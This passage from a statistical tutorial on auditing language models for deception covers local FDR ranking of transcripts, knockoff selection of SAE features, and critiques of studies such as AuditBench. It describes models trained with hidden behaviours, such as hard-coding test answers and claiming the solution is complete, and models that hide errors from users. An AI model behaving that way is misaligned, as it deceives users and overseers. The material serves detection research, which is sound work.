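Xiang and colleagues define local FDR as a relative frequency, so 31% is the chance that a transcript is innocent when all we know about it is that it scored 4.5. Each transcript either contains deception or doesn't, and the 31% describes the whole group of transcripts with that score. An auditor who knows something else about the transcript, such as which model produced it, should compare it with a narrower group.

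An auditor can use the FDR to choose the list and the local FDR to show how certain each item on it is, a suggestion Efron agreed with in his *Rejoinder* (2008) to comments on the two-groups paper. A reviewer would then receive the same 34 transcripts as before, each with its own probability of being innocent. Alternatively, the auditor can set a limit on the local FDR. Efron uses 20%, a choice he admits is subjective, though the best limit depends on the cost of a review and the value of catching a deception. In the million-transcript screen, a 20% limit means a cut-off of about 4.65, which selects about 26 deceptive transcripts and two innocent ones.

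### Estimating it from the scores

An auditor doesn't know the curves and has to estimate them. Efron's method has five steps:

1. Convert each p-value to a *z*-value.
2. Fix the innocent curve *f*₀, using either the standard normal curve or an empirical null.
3. Estimate the overall curve *f*. Divide the *z*-values into narrow bins, count the transcripts in each, and fit a smooth curve to the counts. Efron models the logarithm of the curve as a seventh-degree polynomial, fitted by Poisson regression, a standard method for counts.
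4. Estimate the innocent fraction π₀.
5. Multiply *f*₀ by π₀ and divide by *f*.

The auditor does not have to model the deceptive transcripts, because the method counts all transcripts near a given score, and the only prediction needed is the number of innocent ones. In the prostate data, 17 genes scored between 3.1 and 3.3, where the standard normal curve predicted 2.68 genes with no real effect. That gives a local FDR of 2.68/17, or 16%. The smooth curve, which also uses neighbouring bins, gave 24%.

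As with Storey's method, estimating the innocent fraction hardly matters when deception is rare. The second step matters much more, and recent work tries to assume less about the innocent curve. In *Estimating the local false discovery rate under an unknown symmetric null*, Xiang, Fithian and colleagues (2026) assume only that the curve is symmetric about zero, so the number of items near −4.5 indicates how many innocent ones to expect near 4.5. The deception scores of innocent transcripts may well not be symmetric, because fiction and sarcasm raise some of them and nothing obvious lowers as many.

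The estimates also show how much deception the list leaves out. Multiplying the number of transcripts in a bin by one minus the local FDR estimates how many of them are deceptive. About 19 of the roughly 47 transcripts between 4.0 and 4.5 are deceptive. Efron measures a screen's power by the average local FDR of the real effects, which he would like to be around 0.2. It was 0.68 in the prostate data, where he estimated that over 400 genes had real effects but could report only 51 at a local FDR of 0.2 or less. The average is 0.61 for the million transcripts, so a typical deceptive transcript has a score at which most transcripts are innocent.

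### Few data in the far tail

The estimate is least reliable at the high scores where the auditor needs it. On average, about 10 of the million transcripts score between 4.4 and 4.6, and 3.3 of these are innocent. By chance, the auditor might easily see 7 or 14 transcripts in that range instead. Dividing 3.3 by these counts gives a local FDR of 47% or 24%.

Fitting a smooth curve reduces this noise but can introduce bias. The same polynomial has to fit both the hundreds of thousands of transcripts near zero and a small bump of 100 deceptive ones around 4, so it may flatten the bump. The auditor should compare the fitted curve with the raw counts above 4.

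Efron measured the error in simulations with 1,500 tests, 150 of which had real effects. With a known innocent curve, the typical error in the estimated local FDR was about 8% of its value at a score of 3 and 11% at a score of 4. With an empirical null, it was 25% at 3 and 50% at 4. An auditor looking for 100 real effects among a million tests should expect larger errors, because real effects are much rarer there.

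Soloff and colleagues' "support line" procedure doesn't require fitting a curve, and it limits the chance that the last lead on the list is false. Like BH, it compares the sorted p-values with a rising line, here *kℓ*/*m* at rank *k*, where *ℓ* is a level the auditor chooses. It selects everything up to the p-value furthest below the line, whereas BH continues to the last p-value below it. If the p-values are independent and those from innocent outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the last lead is false with probability π₀*ℓ*.

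For the ten p-values worked by hand earlier, BH at 0.1 selected five leads. With *ℓ* = 0.1, the support line procedure selects only three, because the third p-value, 0.012, is 0.018 below the line, further than any other. With *ℓ* = 0.2, it selects the same five as BH. It is more sensible to compare BH at 0.1 with *ℓ* = 0.2, since an auditor who tolerates 10% false leads overall should accept a higher risk that the last lead is false.

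The guarantee holds for any number of tests, but again only on average over repeated screens. In any one screen, the local FDR at the chosen cut-off can be well above or below *ℓ*. Soloff and colleagues show that this gap shrinks only with the cube root of the number of tests, so halving it takes about eight times as many tests. Conformal p-values don't meet the conditions for the guarantee, because they take only certain values and are computed from the same reference set.

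### Correcting the estimate with labelled leads

Once reviewers have examined some leads, the auditor can check the estimated local FDRs against their findings. Suppose the estimates for the 18 leads scoring between 4.5 and 5 average 17%, which predicts about three innocent transcripts, but reviewers find nine. The 95% confidence interval for the innocent share is then 26% to 74%, so the estimates were almost certainly too low. More innocent transcripts probably score this high than the auditor's innocent curve predicts.

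A logistic regression of the reviewers' verdicts on the scores uses the labels more efficiently than separate bins. If the innocent and deceptive scores follow normal curves of equal width, as in the imaginary screen, the logarithm of the odds of deception is a straight line:

log odds of deception = 4*z* − 17.2

The auditor then has to estimate only two numbers, and a few dozen labels can give a rough idea of both. A straight line will be wrong somewhere if the curves differ in width or shape.

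Reviewing only high-scoring transcripts doesn't bias the estimate at a given score if reviewers chose transcripts by score alone. If they also favored transcripts that mentioned money, the labels might not represent other transcripts with the same score. Labels above 4.5 also provide no direct evidence about lower scores, so reviewing some of the 47 transcripts between 4.0 and 4.5 would help.

### Calibrated probabilities and changes in the base rate

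Many classifiers give a probability of deception instead of a raw score. Such a classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 70% of the transcripts given a 70% probability are deceptive. One minus the true local FDR is also a calibrated probability, and Xiang and colleagues prove that no other calibrated forecast based on the same score makes finer distinctions. A classifier normally learns its probabilities from labelled examples, while an auditor can estimate local FDR from unlabelled scores and an innocent curve.

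A classifier's probabilities can be badly off on new data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes predicting whether a conversation has high stakes were reasonably calibrated on some datasets but particularly poorly calibrated on two that were held out for evaluation. The probes also gave consistently lower estimates than the GPT-4o judge that supplied the labels.

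Even a perfectly calibrated classifier becomes wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose its training data were half deceptive. A score of 4.5 is about 22,000 times as likely for a deceptive transcript as for an innocent one, so the classifier would give a 99.995% probability of deception. To adapt this to the million transcripts, the auditor multiplies the odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old:

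22,026 × (1/9,999) / (1/1) ≈ 2.2

Odds of 2.2 to 1 are a 69% probability of deception, which matches the local FDR of 31%.

An old local FDR estimate also becomes wrong when the base rate of deception changes. If next month's model deceives only one user in 100,000, the local FDR at a score of 4.5 rises from 31% to 82%. If it deceives one in 1,000, the local FDR falls to 4%. The auditor can re-estimate the overall curve from the new scores, but ten deceptive transcripts in a million would be very few to estimate it from. Adjusting the old odds instead requires a good guess at the new base rate. It also assumes that deceptive transcripts score as they did before, which may not be true of a new model that lies in new ways.

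AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it doesn't reflect any of this. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against deepfake fraud, recommends reporting the share of interventions that are justified for a range of plausible base rates. That would also be a sensible way to report local FDRs.

### Ranking by local FDR

Wenguang Sun and Tony Cai proved in 2007 that ranking items by local FDR is the best way to find real effects at a given error rate. In *Simultaneous Testing of Grouped Hypotheses*, Cai and Sun describe the procedure, which is to sort the items from lowest to highest local FDR and keep selecting while the average local FDR of the selected items is at most the target. Each selected item adds its local FDR to the expected number of false leads, and one minus its local FDR to the expected number of true ones. Passing over an item for one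 with a higher local FDR would therefore give fewer true leads and more false ones on average.

In the basic million-transcript screen, ranking by local FDR gives the same order as ranking by p-value, because local FDR falls steadily as the score rises. Ranking by local FDR helps when the highest scores are not the most suspicious. Suppose the million also include 50 harmless rehearsals of lies, which score about 7, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A transcript that scores 7 is then 99% likely to be innocent, while one that scores 5 is still only 6% likely to be innocent. If the auditor calculates p-values from all innocent transcripts together, the rehearsals have the smallest p-values, and BH at 0.1 will usually select nothing. Ranking by local FDR selects transcripts that score from about 4.6 to 5.8, of which about 25 are deceptive and three are innocent.

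This works only if the auditor knows about the rehearsals. A bump at 7 would look like 50 excellent discoveries to an auditor who had only unlabelled scores. Sun and Cai's theorem assumes that the auditor knows the innocent fraction and both curves, and that the scores are independent draws from the mixture.

They also showed that a version with estimated curves does as well in the limit of very many tests. But *Asymptotic Bayes-optimality under sparsity of some multiple testing procedures* (2010) points out that this result assumes a fixed proportion of real effects. If that proportion is 10%, adding tests soon provides plenty of real effects for estimating the curves. If it is 1 in 10,000, even a million transcripts provide only about 100, so the theorem is weak evidence that the estimated version would do well in such a screen.

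The error rate in the theorem is the marginal FDR, the expected number of false leads divided by the expected number of leads. *Optimal control of false discovery criteria in the two-group model* (Heller, 2019) shows that selecting the items with the lowest local FDRs is still best for the ordinary FDR, but the cut-off has to depend on all the scores in the screen.

### Separate estimates by task, model and language

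Separate estimates for different kinds of transcript can change the ranking much more. In the earlier example, 10,000 of the million transcripts contain a tool error, including 50 of the 100 deceptive ones. The base rate of deception is therefore 1 in 200 among transcripts with a tool error and about 1 in 20,000 among the rest.

| Score | Local FDR, all together | With a tool error | Without a tool error |
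|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 96% | 33% | 98% |
| 4.0 | 77% | 6% | 87% |
| 4.5 | 31% | 0.9% | 47% |
| 5.0 | 6% | 0.1% | 11% |

A transcript that scores 3.5 and contains a tool error is a better lead than one that scores 4.5 but contains no tool error. An auditor who ignored tool errors would rank them the other way round.

Cai and Sun prove that the best procedure is to estimate local FDR within each group, then rank all the items together and apply one local FDR cut-off. Here, an overall FDR target of 10% allows a local FDR of up to about 41%, which corresponds to a score cut-off of 3.4 for transcripts with a tool error and 4.6 for those without. This finds about 50 deceptive transcripts, compared with 31 when the auditor ignores the groups. Running the procedure separately in each group at 10% would find 49 or 50, so nearly all of the gain comes from estimating local FDR within each group.

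Models may need separate estimates because detectors work better on some than on others. When Cooney and colleagues used a probe based on the question "Did you lie?", its balanced accuracy ranged from 0.68 on Qwen3-4B to 0.84 on MiniMax-M2.7. If one model's deceptive transcripts scored 3 on average instead of 4, a transcript from that model that scored 4.5 would have a 55% chance of being innocent instead of 31%. The type of deception matters too. On one dataset, Natarajan and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697 by matching the probe to the type of deception.

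The innocent curve itself may differ between languages. If every transcript in one language scores half a point higher, a score of 4.5 in that language is equivalent to 4.0 elsewhere, and the local FDR is 77%. Cai and Sun warn against pooling groups with different innocent curves, because rejecting the pooled null for an item doesn't imply rejecting the null for its own group.

Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous Inference*, gives an example where pooling caused both false selections and missed ones. Researchers compared brain scans of six dyslexic and six other children at 15,443 locations. BH at 0.1 selected 198 locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. When Efron analysed the halves separately, BH selected 281 locations in the front and none in the back. However, scores in one strip of the front were higher across their whole range, perhaps because of the scanner. When he gave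 the 1,956 locations in that strip their own empirical null, none stood out.

Small groups rarely have enough data for a separate analysis, and Efron considers a few hundred items the minimum. For smaller ones he proves a formula that starts from the pooled estimate:

local FDR in the group = pooled local FDR × (group's share of innocent items at this score) / (group's share of all items at this score)

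Transcripts with tool errors make up about 1% of innocent transcripts at every score, but 35% of all transcripts that score 4.5. The formula gives 31% × 1/35, or about 0.9%, as in the table. The auditor can estimate the group's share of all transcripts at each score with a logistic regression over all the scores. To estimate a small group's share of innocent transcripts, the auditor has to assume that its innocent transcripts have the same score distribution as those in the whole screen. That would be wrong for a language whose innocent transcripts score higher. One way to check the assumption is to see whether the group's share stays constant among scores near zero, where nearly all transcripts are innocent.

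Some characteristics, such as transcript length, don't divide naturally into groups. *Covariate-localized False Discovery Rates* (2026) lets the innocent fraction and the curve for real effects vary with such characteristics, but keeps the innocent curve the same for all items. An auditor could use this method if deception were more common in long agent runs. If long innocent runs also scored higher than short ones, the auditor would first have to correct the scores for length.

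## Knockoffs: finding which neurons or features carry a deception signal

An auditor can also screen the features inside a model to learn which ones carry information about deception. Testing each feature separately works badly. It would flag many features that are associated with deception only because they tend to be active at the same time as a feature that matters. Knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features, let the auditor filter these out while still limiting the false discovery rate.

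### Bystanders and the conditional question

Suppose an auditor has 2,000 labelled transcripts, half of them deceptive. One feature, active when the model claims an action it never took, has a correlation of 0.4 with the label. Forty others, for things like refunds and apologies, have a correlation of 0.5 with that feature and no other connection to deception. Each of the forty has a correlation of about 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 with the label. The standard error is about 0.022, so the estimated correlations will typically be nine standard errors from zero and pass even a Bonferroni correction. Multiple-testing corrections don't remove these features because their association with the label is real, as it was for the money feature that merely tracked refunds.

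Under the stricter conditional null, a feature doesn't help predict the label once we know the activity of all the other features. This is true of the forty bystanders, so selecting any of them would count as an error.

Testing features one at a time can also miss important ones. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that fits deception well. Suppose one feature is active when a payment has succeeded and another when the model reports success, each in a random half of transcripts. The model misleads the user whenever the two disagree. Neither feature alone is associated with deception, but together they determine it. A conditional test can find both if it allows for interactions between features.

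Ordinary regression also addresses the conditional question, but its p-values are unreliable when there are many features. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 40% as many features as observations. For features with no effect, between 1.5% and 2.3% of p-values were 0.001 or less, when only 0.1% should have been. With more features than observations, the standard p-values don't exist. Knockoffs don't use p-values, so they avoid this problem.

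### Building the copies

Barber and Candès introduced the method for linear regression in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014). A later version by Candès and colleagues, Model-X knockoffs, works for any relationship between the label and the features, but the auditor has to know the joint distribution of the features. This suits features inside a model because the auditor can estimate that distribution from unlabelled activity, which is much easier to collect than labelled examples of deception.

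Let *X*₁ to *X*ₘ be the activity of *m* features in a transcript, and *Y* its label. Their knockoffs must have two properties:

1. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all 2*m* variables unchanged.
2. Given the real features, the knockoffs contain no further information about *Y*. This is automatic if the auditor creates them without looking at the labels.

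The first property means that the knockoff of a refund feature has the same correlation with an apology feature as the refund feature does. Shuffling the refund feature's values between transcripts would destroy that correlation, so a shuffled copy would poorly represent a feature that carries no deception signal but is correlated with features that do.

If the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, the auditor can draw exact knockoffs. Suppose each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and let Σ be their correlation matrix. The features and knockoffs together should have the covariance matrix

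[ Σ, Σ − *D* ; Σ − *D*, Σ ]

where *D* is a diagonal matrix with entries *s*₁ to *s*ₘ. For a transcript with activity *x*, written as a row, the auditor draws the knockoffs from a normal distribution with mean *x* − *x*Σ⁻¹*D* and covariance 2*D* − *D*Σ⁻¹*D*.

The correlation between a feature and its knockoff is 1 − *s*. A large *s* is better, because a feature that hardly differs from its knockoff cannot outperform it. But strong correlations between features force *s* to be small. The simplest construction, called equicorrelated, sets *s* for every feature to 1 or twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, whichever is smaller. For two features correlated at 0.8, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.2, so *s* is 0.4 and each feature has a correlation of 0.6 with its knockoff. If the two features are correlated at 0.99, each has a correlation of 0.98 with its knockoff, and the auditor has little chance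 of discovering either feature.

With thousands of features, the smallest eigenvalue is usually tiny. In a genetic study of Crohn's disease, Candès and colleagues found that the equicorrelated construction gave an average *s* of 0.08, while a more elaborate one gave 0.57. They had already grouped near-identical genetic variants and tested one representative of each group, which reduced 377,749 variants to 71,145. An auditor could also group features that respond to almost the same thing, though a lead would then point to a group instead of a single feature.

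### Comparing each feature with its copy

The auditor next fits a model that predicts the label from all 2*m* variables. A common choice is the lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. The comparison statistic for feature *j* is

*W*ⱼ = |coefficient of the feature| − |coefficient of its knockoff|

A large positive *W* is evidence that the feature carries information the others lack. Other measures of importance also work, as long as swapping a feature with its knockoff reverses the sign of its *W* and leaves every other *W* unchanged.

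For an innocent feature, meaning one that satisfies the conditional null, *W* is equally likely to be positive or negative. By the first property, swapping the feature with its knockoff in every transcript doesn't change the joint distribution of the features and knockoffs. Their relationship with the label also stays the same, because neither the innocent feature nor its knockoff is informative about the label given the other features. The swapped data therefore have the same distribution as the original data. Since the swap turns *W* into −*W*, *W* and −*W* have the same distribution. The same argument applies to any set of innocent features at once, so their signs behave like independent coin tosses, whatever the sizes of the *W*s.

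This gives the auditor a way to count errors. About as many innocent features will have a *W* of *t* or more as have a *W* of −*t* or less. The auditor can't tell which of the high-scoring features are innocent, but can count all the features at −*t* or below and use that as an estimate. If a few real features are among them, the estimate is too high, which is the safe direction. The knockoff+ rule uses the smallest threshold *t* at which

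(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

and selects every feature with a *W* of at least *t*. Suppose a screen gives these counts:

| Threshold *t* | *W* ≥ *t* | *W* ≤ −*t* | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 0 | 1/12 = 8% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 1 | 2/25 = 8% |
| 0.2 | 40 | 3 | 4/40 = 10% |
| 0.1 | 60 | 9 | 10/60 = 17% |

For a *q* of 0.1, the auditor would use the 0.2 threshold and select 40 features. If the knockoffs are valid, the FDR is at most *q* for any number of transcripts and any relationship between features and label.

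### Why three features are too few

The 1 in the numerator sets a minimum length for the list. When no feature has a *W* of −*t* or less, the estimated false share is still 1 divided by the number of selected features. At a *q* of 0.1, knockoff+ therefore selects either no features or at least 10. The minimum is 20 at a *q* of 0.05 and 5 at a *q* of 0.2.

Suppose exactly three features carry the deception signal, and their *W*s are far larger than all the others. To reach ten selections, the auditor needs the next seven features to have positive *W*s as well. None of those seven carries the signal, so the chance that all are positive is 1 in 128. Longer lists that include a negative *W* add almost nothing to the chance of a selection. So however strong the signal is, Knockoff+ selects no features in more than 99% of cases, and when it does select ten, seven are false.

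If nine features carried the signal, the result would depend on the sign of the tenth *W*, so the auditor would get a list about half the time and nothing otherwise. Gimenez and Zou (2018), in *Improving the Stability of the Knockoff Procedure*, observed this kind of instability in simulations and proposed making several knockoffs of each feature at once. An innocent feature then has a chance of only 1/(κ + 1) of beating all κ of its knockoffs, and the minimum falls to 1/(*q*κ), rounded up:

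| Knockoffs per feature | Minimum selections at *q* = 0.1 | Largest equicorrelated *s*, as a multiple of the smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.25 |

With four knockoffs per feature, the procedure could discover the three deception features. But each knockoff would have to resemble its original more closely, as the last column shows. In Gimenez and Zou's simulations with 100 features, using several knockoffs gave much more power than using one when few features mattered, and slightly less when many did.

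Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022), in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*, instead apply a fallback test to each feature that ordinary knockoffs don't select. Their procedure selects everything that ordinary knockoffs select and sometimes more, with the same limit on the FDR. In one simulation, 10 of 1,000 variables had real effects. Ordinary knockoffs did much better than BH at an FDR of 0.2 but failed at 0.1 and below, while the calibrated version beat both. It takes a few times as long to run as ordinary knockoffs. Luo and colleagues implemented it for linear regression, so a yes-or-no deception label would need the Model-X extension they describe.

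The auditor can instead compute a p-value for each feature with the conditional randomization test of Candès and colleagues. This means repeatedly redrawing the feature from its distribution given all the others, refitting the model each time and counting how often the redrawn feature looks at least as important as the real one. BH can then select as few as one feature, although its usual guarantee doesn't cover every kind of dependence between these p-values. But the test takes a lot of computing time. For BH to select three features out of 512 at level 0.1, each needs a p-value of at most 0.0006, which takes about 1,700 refits per feature, or 870,000 in total. In one comparison by Candès and colleagues, the test had somewhat more power than knockoffs but took three years of computing time instead of six hours.

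Dropping the 1 from the numerator removes the minimum number of selections but weakens the guarantee, because the rule then limits only a modified FDR that adds 1/*q* to the number of selections in the denominator. At a *q* of 0.1, a list of three selections that are all false would count as 3/13, or 23%, false.

### Different knockoffs, different leads

Knockoffs are generated randomly, so two auditors with the same data can get different lists of neurons or features. Candès and colleagues ran their Crohn's disease analysis ten times. Each run selected 18 groups of genetic variants on average, but 38 different groups appeared at least once. Only five appeared in every run, and 11 appeared in just one.

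Keeping the features that most runs agree on loses the guarantee on the FDR. Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, combine runs in a way that preserves it. In each run, a selected feature receives an e-value of *m* / (1 + the number of features at or below the negative threshold), and every other feature receives zero. The auditor averages each feature's e-values over the runs, then selects the largest group of *k* features whose averages are all at least *m*/(*qk*). Ren and Barber recommend using half the target FDR within each run.

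They tested this on 219 mutations in 1,840 HIV samples, with 100 sets of knockoffs per analysis. When they repeated the whole analysis 50 times, it selected nearly every mutation in either almost all of the repeats or almost none. In simulations, the combined method had about the same power as a single run for strong signals and less for weak ones. The combined method doesn't help when only three features carry the signal, because no e-value can be larger than *m*, so *k* still has to be at least 1/*q*, or ten.

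### The sparse autoencoder study

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to sparse autoencoder features of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The study looked for features related to sentiment, not deception, using sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences through the model and recorded the activity of 32,768 features in one layer. He kept the 512 with the highest average activity, made equicorrelated Gaussian knockoffs of them and compared each feature with its knockoff using a lasso logistic regression.

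At a target FDR of 0.1, knockoff+ set the threshold at 0.158 and selected 129 features, which means at most 11 features had a *W* of −0.158 or less. An imbalance this large would be strong evidence of real signal if the knockoffs were valid.

The validity of these knockoffs is uncertain because Enkhbayar modelled the features as Gaussian, and sparse autoencoder features are zero most of the time. The feature with the third-highest *W* was active in only 5.2% of sentences. A Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero, so it is easy to tell apart from the original. Enkhbayar writes that the method does not assume normality, which is true of the selection rule but not of the knockoffs he used.

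*Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) measures such errors by comparing the probability that a feature and its knockoff have a given pair of values with the probability that they have those values swapped. If the feature is 0 and its knockoff is 0.3, the swapped values are essentially impossible, so the first property clearly fails. This may or may not affect the lasso's results. Gaussian knockoffs match only the averages and correlations of the features. If two features are active together in a more complicated way, a bystander may predict the label better than its knockoff does, which would make the bystander's *W* positive too often. In one simulation in *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018), fitting a single Gaussian to data from a mixture of distributions caused correlated innocent features to be selected, and the FDR was 56%.

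Other tests are more reassuring. *Nonparametric Bayesian Knockoff Generators for Feature Selection Under Complex Data Structure* (2021) reports that, in simulations of sparse bacterial counts, Gaussian knockoff+ had the best FDR control of the methods compared, though it lost power. Candès and colleagues kept real genetic data, whose values are only 0, 1 or 2, and generated artificial labels from 60 chosen variants. Because they knew which variants determined the labels, they could confirm that the FDR stayed within its limit.

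An auditor should run the same check on sparse autoencoder features. If the check fails, a model with an explicit spike at zero would be a better basis for the knockoffs. *Variable Selection for Multi-Source Count Data with Controlled False Discovery Rate* (2024) describes such a model for counts, but that model would need adapting to continuous activity.

Enkhbayar used one random seed, so it is unclear how many of the 129 features a second set of knockoffs would select. *DiffKnock* (2025) repeated an analysis of gene data 100 times. The most stable genes appeared in more than half of the runs when there were 20 to 100 candidates, but much less often when there were 500. The FDR limit also applies to the average share of false discoveries over repetitions, so it doesn't justify his statement that at most 10% of these 129 features are false discoveries.

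The other supporting figures are weak. Enkhbayar reports that a classifier reached 77.4% accuracy, but he measured this on the sentences used to train it. He describes its inputs in one place as the 129 selected features and in another as all 512 features plus their knockoffs, which would make 1,024 inputs. Even with meaningless inputs and random labels, an unpenalised linear classifier would get about 72% of 4,096 training sentences right using 1,024 inputs, and about 57% using 129. A penalty would lower both figures, but only accuracy on new sentences would show whether the classifier had learned a real signal.

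He also reports that the average *W* of selected features was 5.4 times the average size of *W* among the rest, and that the two groups differed by 1.79 standard deviations. But he had used *W* to sort the features into those groups. Comparing the highest quarter of random normal numbers with the rest would give a difference of about 2.7 standard deviations by the same formula.

### Unselected features and negative *W*

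Enkhbayar's results suggest that some of the features he didn't select are real, although he concludes that this unselected 75% are noise or spurious correlations. Of the 512 *W*s, 332 were positive, so at most 180 were negative. If features with no real signal split evenly between positive and negative, the excess of at least 152 positive values implies at least about 152 real features, give or take 20. He selected only 129, and around 12 of those are probably false, so there should be a few dozen real features among the rest.

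A feature can also satisfy the conditional null and still be highly informative about the label. If two features always had the same activity, neither would add anything to the other, so both would satisfy the null even if they predicted the label perfectly. The other 32,256 features were never tested, and leaving them out also affects which of the 512 are selected. A feature that adds no information of its own can be selected because it correlates with an informative feature outside the 512. Keeping only the most active features would be especially risky in a search for deception, since a feature that responds only to rare lies would have low average activity.

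The five most negative *W*s ranged from −0.297 to −0.445. Enkhbayar interprets these features as misleading, arguing that their knockoffs provided a more useful signal. But he made the knockoffs without using the labels, so they can't contain any information about sentiment that the real features lack. About half of innocent features should have a negative *W* by chance, and knockoff+ relies on this to estimate the number of false selections.

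### What a deception version would need

Nobody seems to have published a knockoff study of deception features. To run one, an auditor would first need enough deceptive transcripts. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 4,096 transcripts would probably contain none, so the auditor would have to collect known cases or provoke new ones. *On the Construction of Knockoffs in Case-Control Studies* (2018) shows that knockoffs remain valid despite this oversampling if researchers build them from a model of unlabelled data, or even of controls alone. The auditor could therefore learn the features' distribution from ordinary traffic and use a small, balanced set of labelled transcripts for the comparison.

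The labels are harder to get right, because knockoffs find features that track whatever the labels measure. In *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), a study of sparse autoencoder features in the small model DistilGPT-2, deception means giving a false answer to a prompt that asks for one. GPT-4 wrote the 1,000 truthful and 1,000 deceptive statements. Features that separate these two sets might respond to falsehood, to fiction or to some habit of GPT-4's writing. Knockoffs could confirm that a feature carries information about the label, but they could not show which of these it responds to.

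Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, distinguish lying from error with test sets that establish the model's beliefs by questioning it separately. In one set, a response counts as a lie if the model denies knowing how to do a hazardous task after showing elsewhere that it knows. Separating lying from role-play and topic requires matched prompts, as it does for permutation tests. Including topic and prompt type in the regression and building the knockoffs conditional on them also helps. A feature then has to carry information about deception that neither the other features nor the topic provides.

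A list of features selected using one type of lie might be useless or harmful for detecting another, even with a valid FDR limit. Moustafa and colleagues trained a linear probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested it on several types of lie. The probe, which read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model lied about itself in a persuasion game, but only 0.13 when it denied having hazardous knowledge. They also found that probes on sparse autoencoder features performed about as well as probes on the model's ordinary activations, so the main reason to use such features is that people may be able to interpret them.

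### From association to causal use

Even with perfect labels, a selected feature might play no part in producing the deception. For example, it could respond to a false sentence the model has already written. To find out, the auditor has to change the feature's activity while the model runs and see whether the model deceives more or less often.

Lim, Leow and Chia did this with Qwen3-4B in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026). They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what a layer of the model computes. The system prompt contained a secret word and an instruction to keep it hidden, and a user then asked for the word. They counted any answer that withheld it as deceptive. Under the definitions used for screening transcripts, openly declining to reveal a secret is not deception, so their results concern confidentiality.

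They traced connections inside the model by hand and kept 112 features that changed the outcome when altered. Reducing the ten most common features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously withheld it. Increasing them made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed it. Knockoffs could not have provided this evidence of causal influence.

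But increasing the same features made the model reveal the word in half the cases where it had withheld it, the opposite of the expected effect. The changes may have been too large. By Lim and colleagues' formula, an increase multiplies a feature's activity by six, and a reduction changes it to minus four times its original value instead of zero. Large changes can disrupt a model in many ways, and a disrupted model may fail to withhold the word.

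The control groups were other features from the same list of 112, so they don't show what equally large changes to ordinary features would do. Lim and colleagues also compared the two most connected features with 28 other pairs and reported p-values below 0.001. Ranking one pair against 28 others can't give a p-value below 1/29, or about 0.03, so the reported values must depend on an assumption about the distribution.

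An auditor with a list from knockoff+ could switch off each selected feature on new transcripts, along with unselected features of similar activity for comparison. If switching off the selected features reduces deception much more, and the model's performance on honest tasks stays the same, those features probably help produce the deception. Each intervention is another test, so a long list needs its own correction for multiple testing. A null result is harder to interpret, because the model might have a second feature with the same effect. An auditor who only wants to detect deception can use a feature that merely accompanies it, provided the association holds in new transcripts.

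## Testing behaviours that an automated auditor proposes as it searches

In the screens described so far, the auditor knew what to test before starting, whether that was a million transcripts or 512 features. An automated auditor is a language model that questions another model and chooses its tests as it goes. It reads some answers, forms a hypothesis such as "the model hides errors when the user mentions a deadline", tests it, and uses the result to choose the next hypothesis. The number and choice of tests then depend on the data, so Bonferroni and BH no longer apply in their usual form.

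Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) built an investigator agent of this kind from Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested it on 56 models. Each model had been trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as hard-coding the answers to software tests and presenting the result as a complete solution. The agent lists ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. With ordinary chat tools, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

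This scoring makes sense for comparing tools on models with one known behaviour, but it doesn't penalise false guesses. A developer who received such a list about a real model would have to check all ten guesses without knowing whether any was right. False leads can also misdirect the search. One tool steered the target model's internal activity towards honesty, and the steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have. Agents with this tool followed up the false confessions, and their success rate fell to 22.3%.

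### Striking examples and real patterns

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditing systems may mistake an example of a behaviour for evidence of a pattern. For example, an agent may hypothesise that a model hides errors more often when users mention deadlines, then find a transcript in which the model hid an error from a user with a deadline. A model that hides errors in 10% of all runs will hide some from these users, so the example can be genuine even if deadlines make no difference. Conversely, proving the pattern doesn't prove that any particular transcript is deceptive.

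When the item is a pattern, the null hypothesis is about a rate. Here, the null hypothesis could be that the model hides errors in at most 10% of runs that mention a deadline, or at most 12% if the auditor wants a margin.

Searching for examples makes false patterns easy to find. Suppose the model hides errors in 10% of runs whatever the user says, and the auditor looks through its transcripts for 50 different circumstances, each present in 20 runs. If the circumstances are unrelated, there is a 43% chance that at least one will have six or more runs with a hidden error. Six out of 20 has a p-value of 0.011 by itself, but that doesn't account for the auditor picking the circumstance because its count was high. To test fairly whether the circumstance matters, the auditor has to collect new runs.

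Even if an agent tests a proposed behaviour on new runs, choosing when to stop can produce a false discovery. If it applies an ordinary 5% test to all the new data so far after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first success, it will accept a nonexistent pattern about 19% of the time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that can keep testing indefinitely is certain to accept such a pattern eventually.

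### E-values as winnings from a bet

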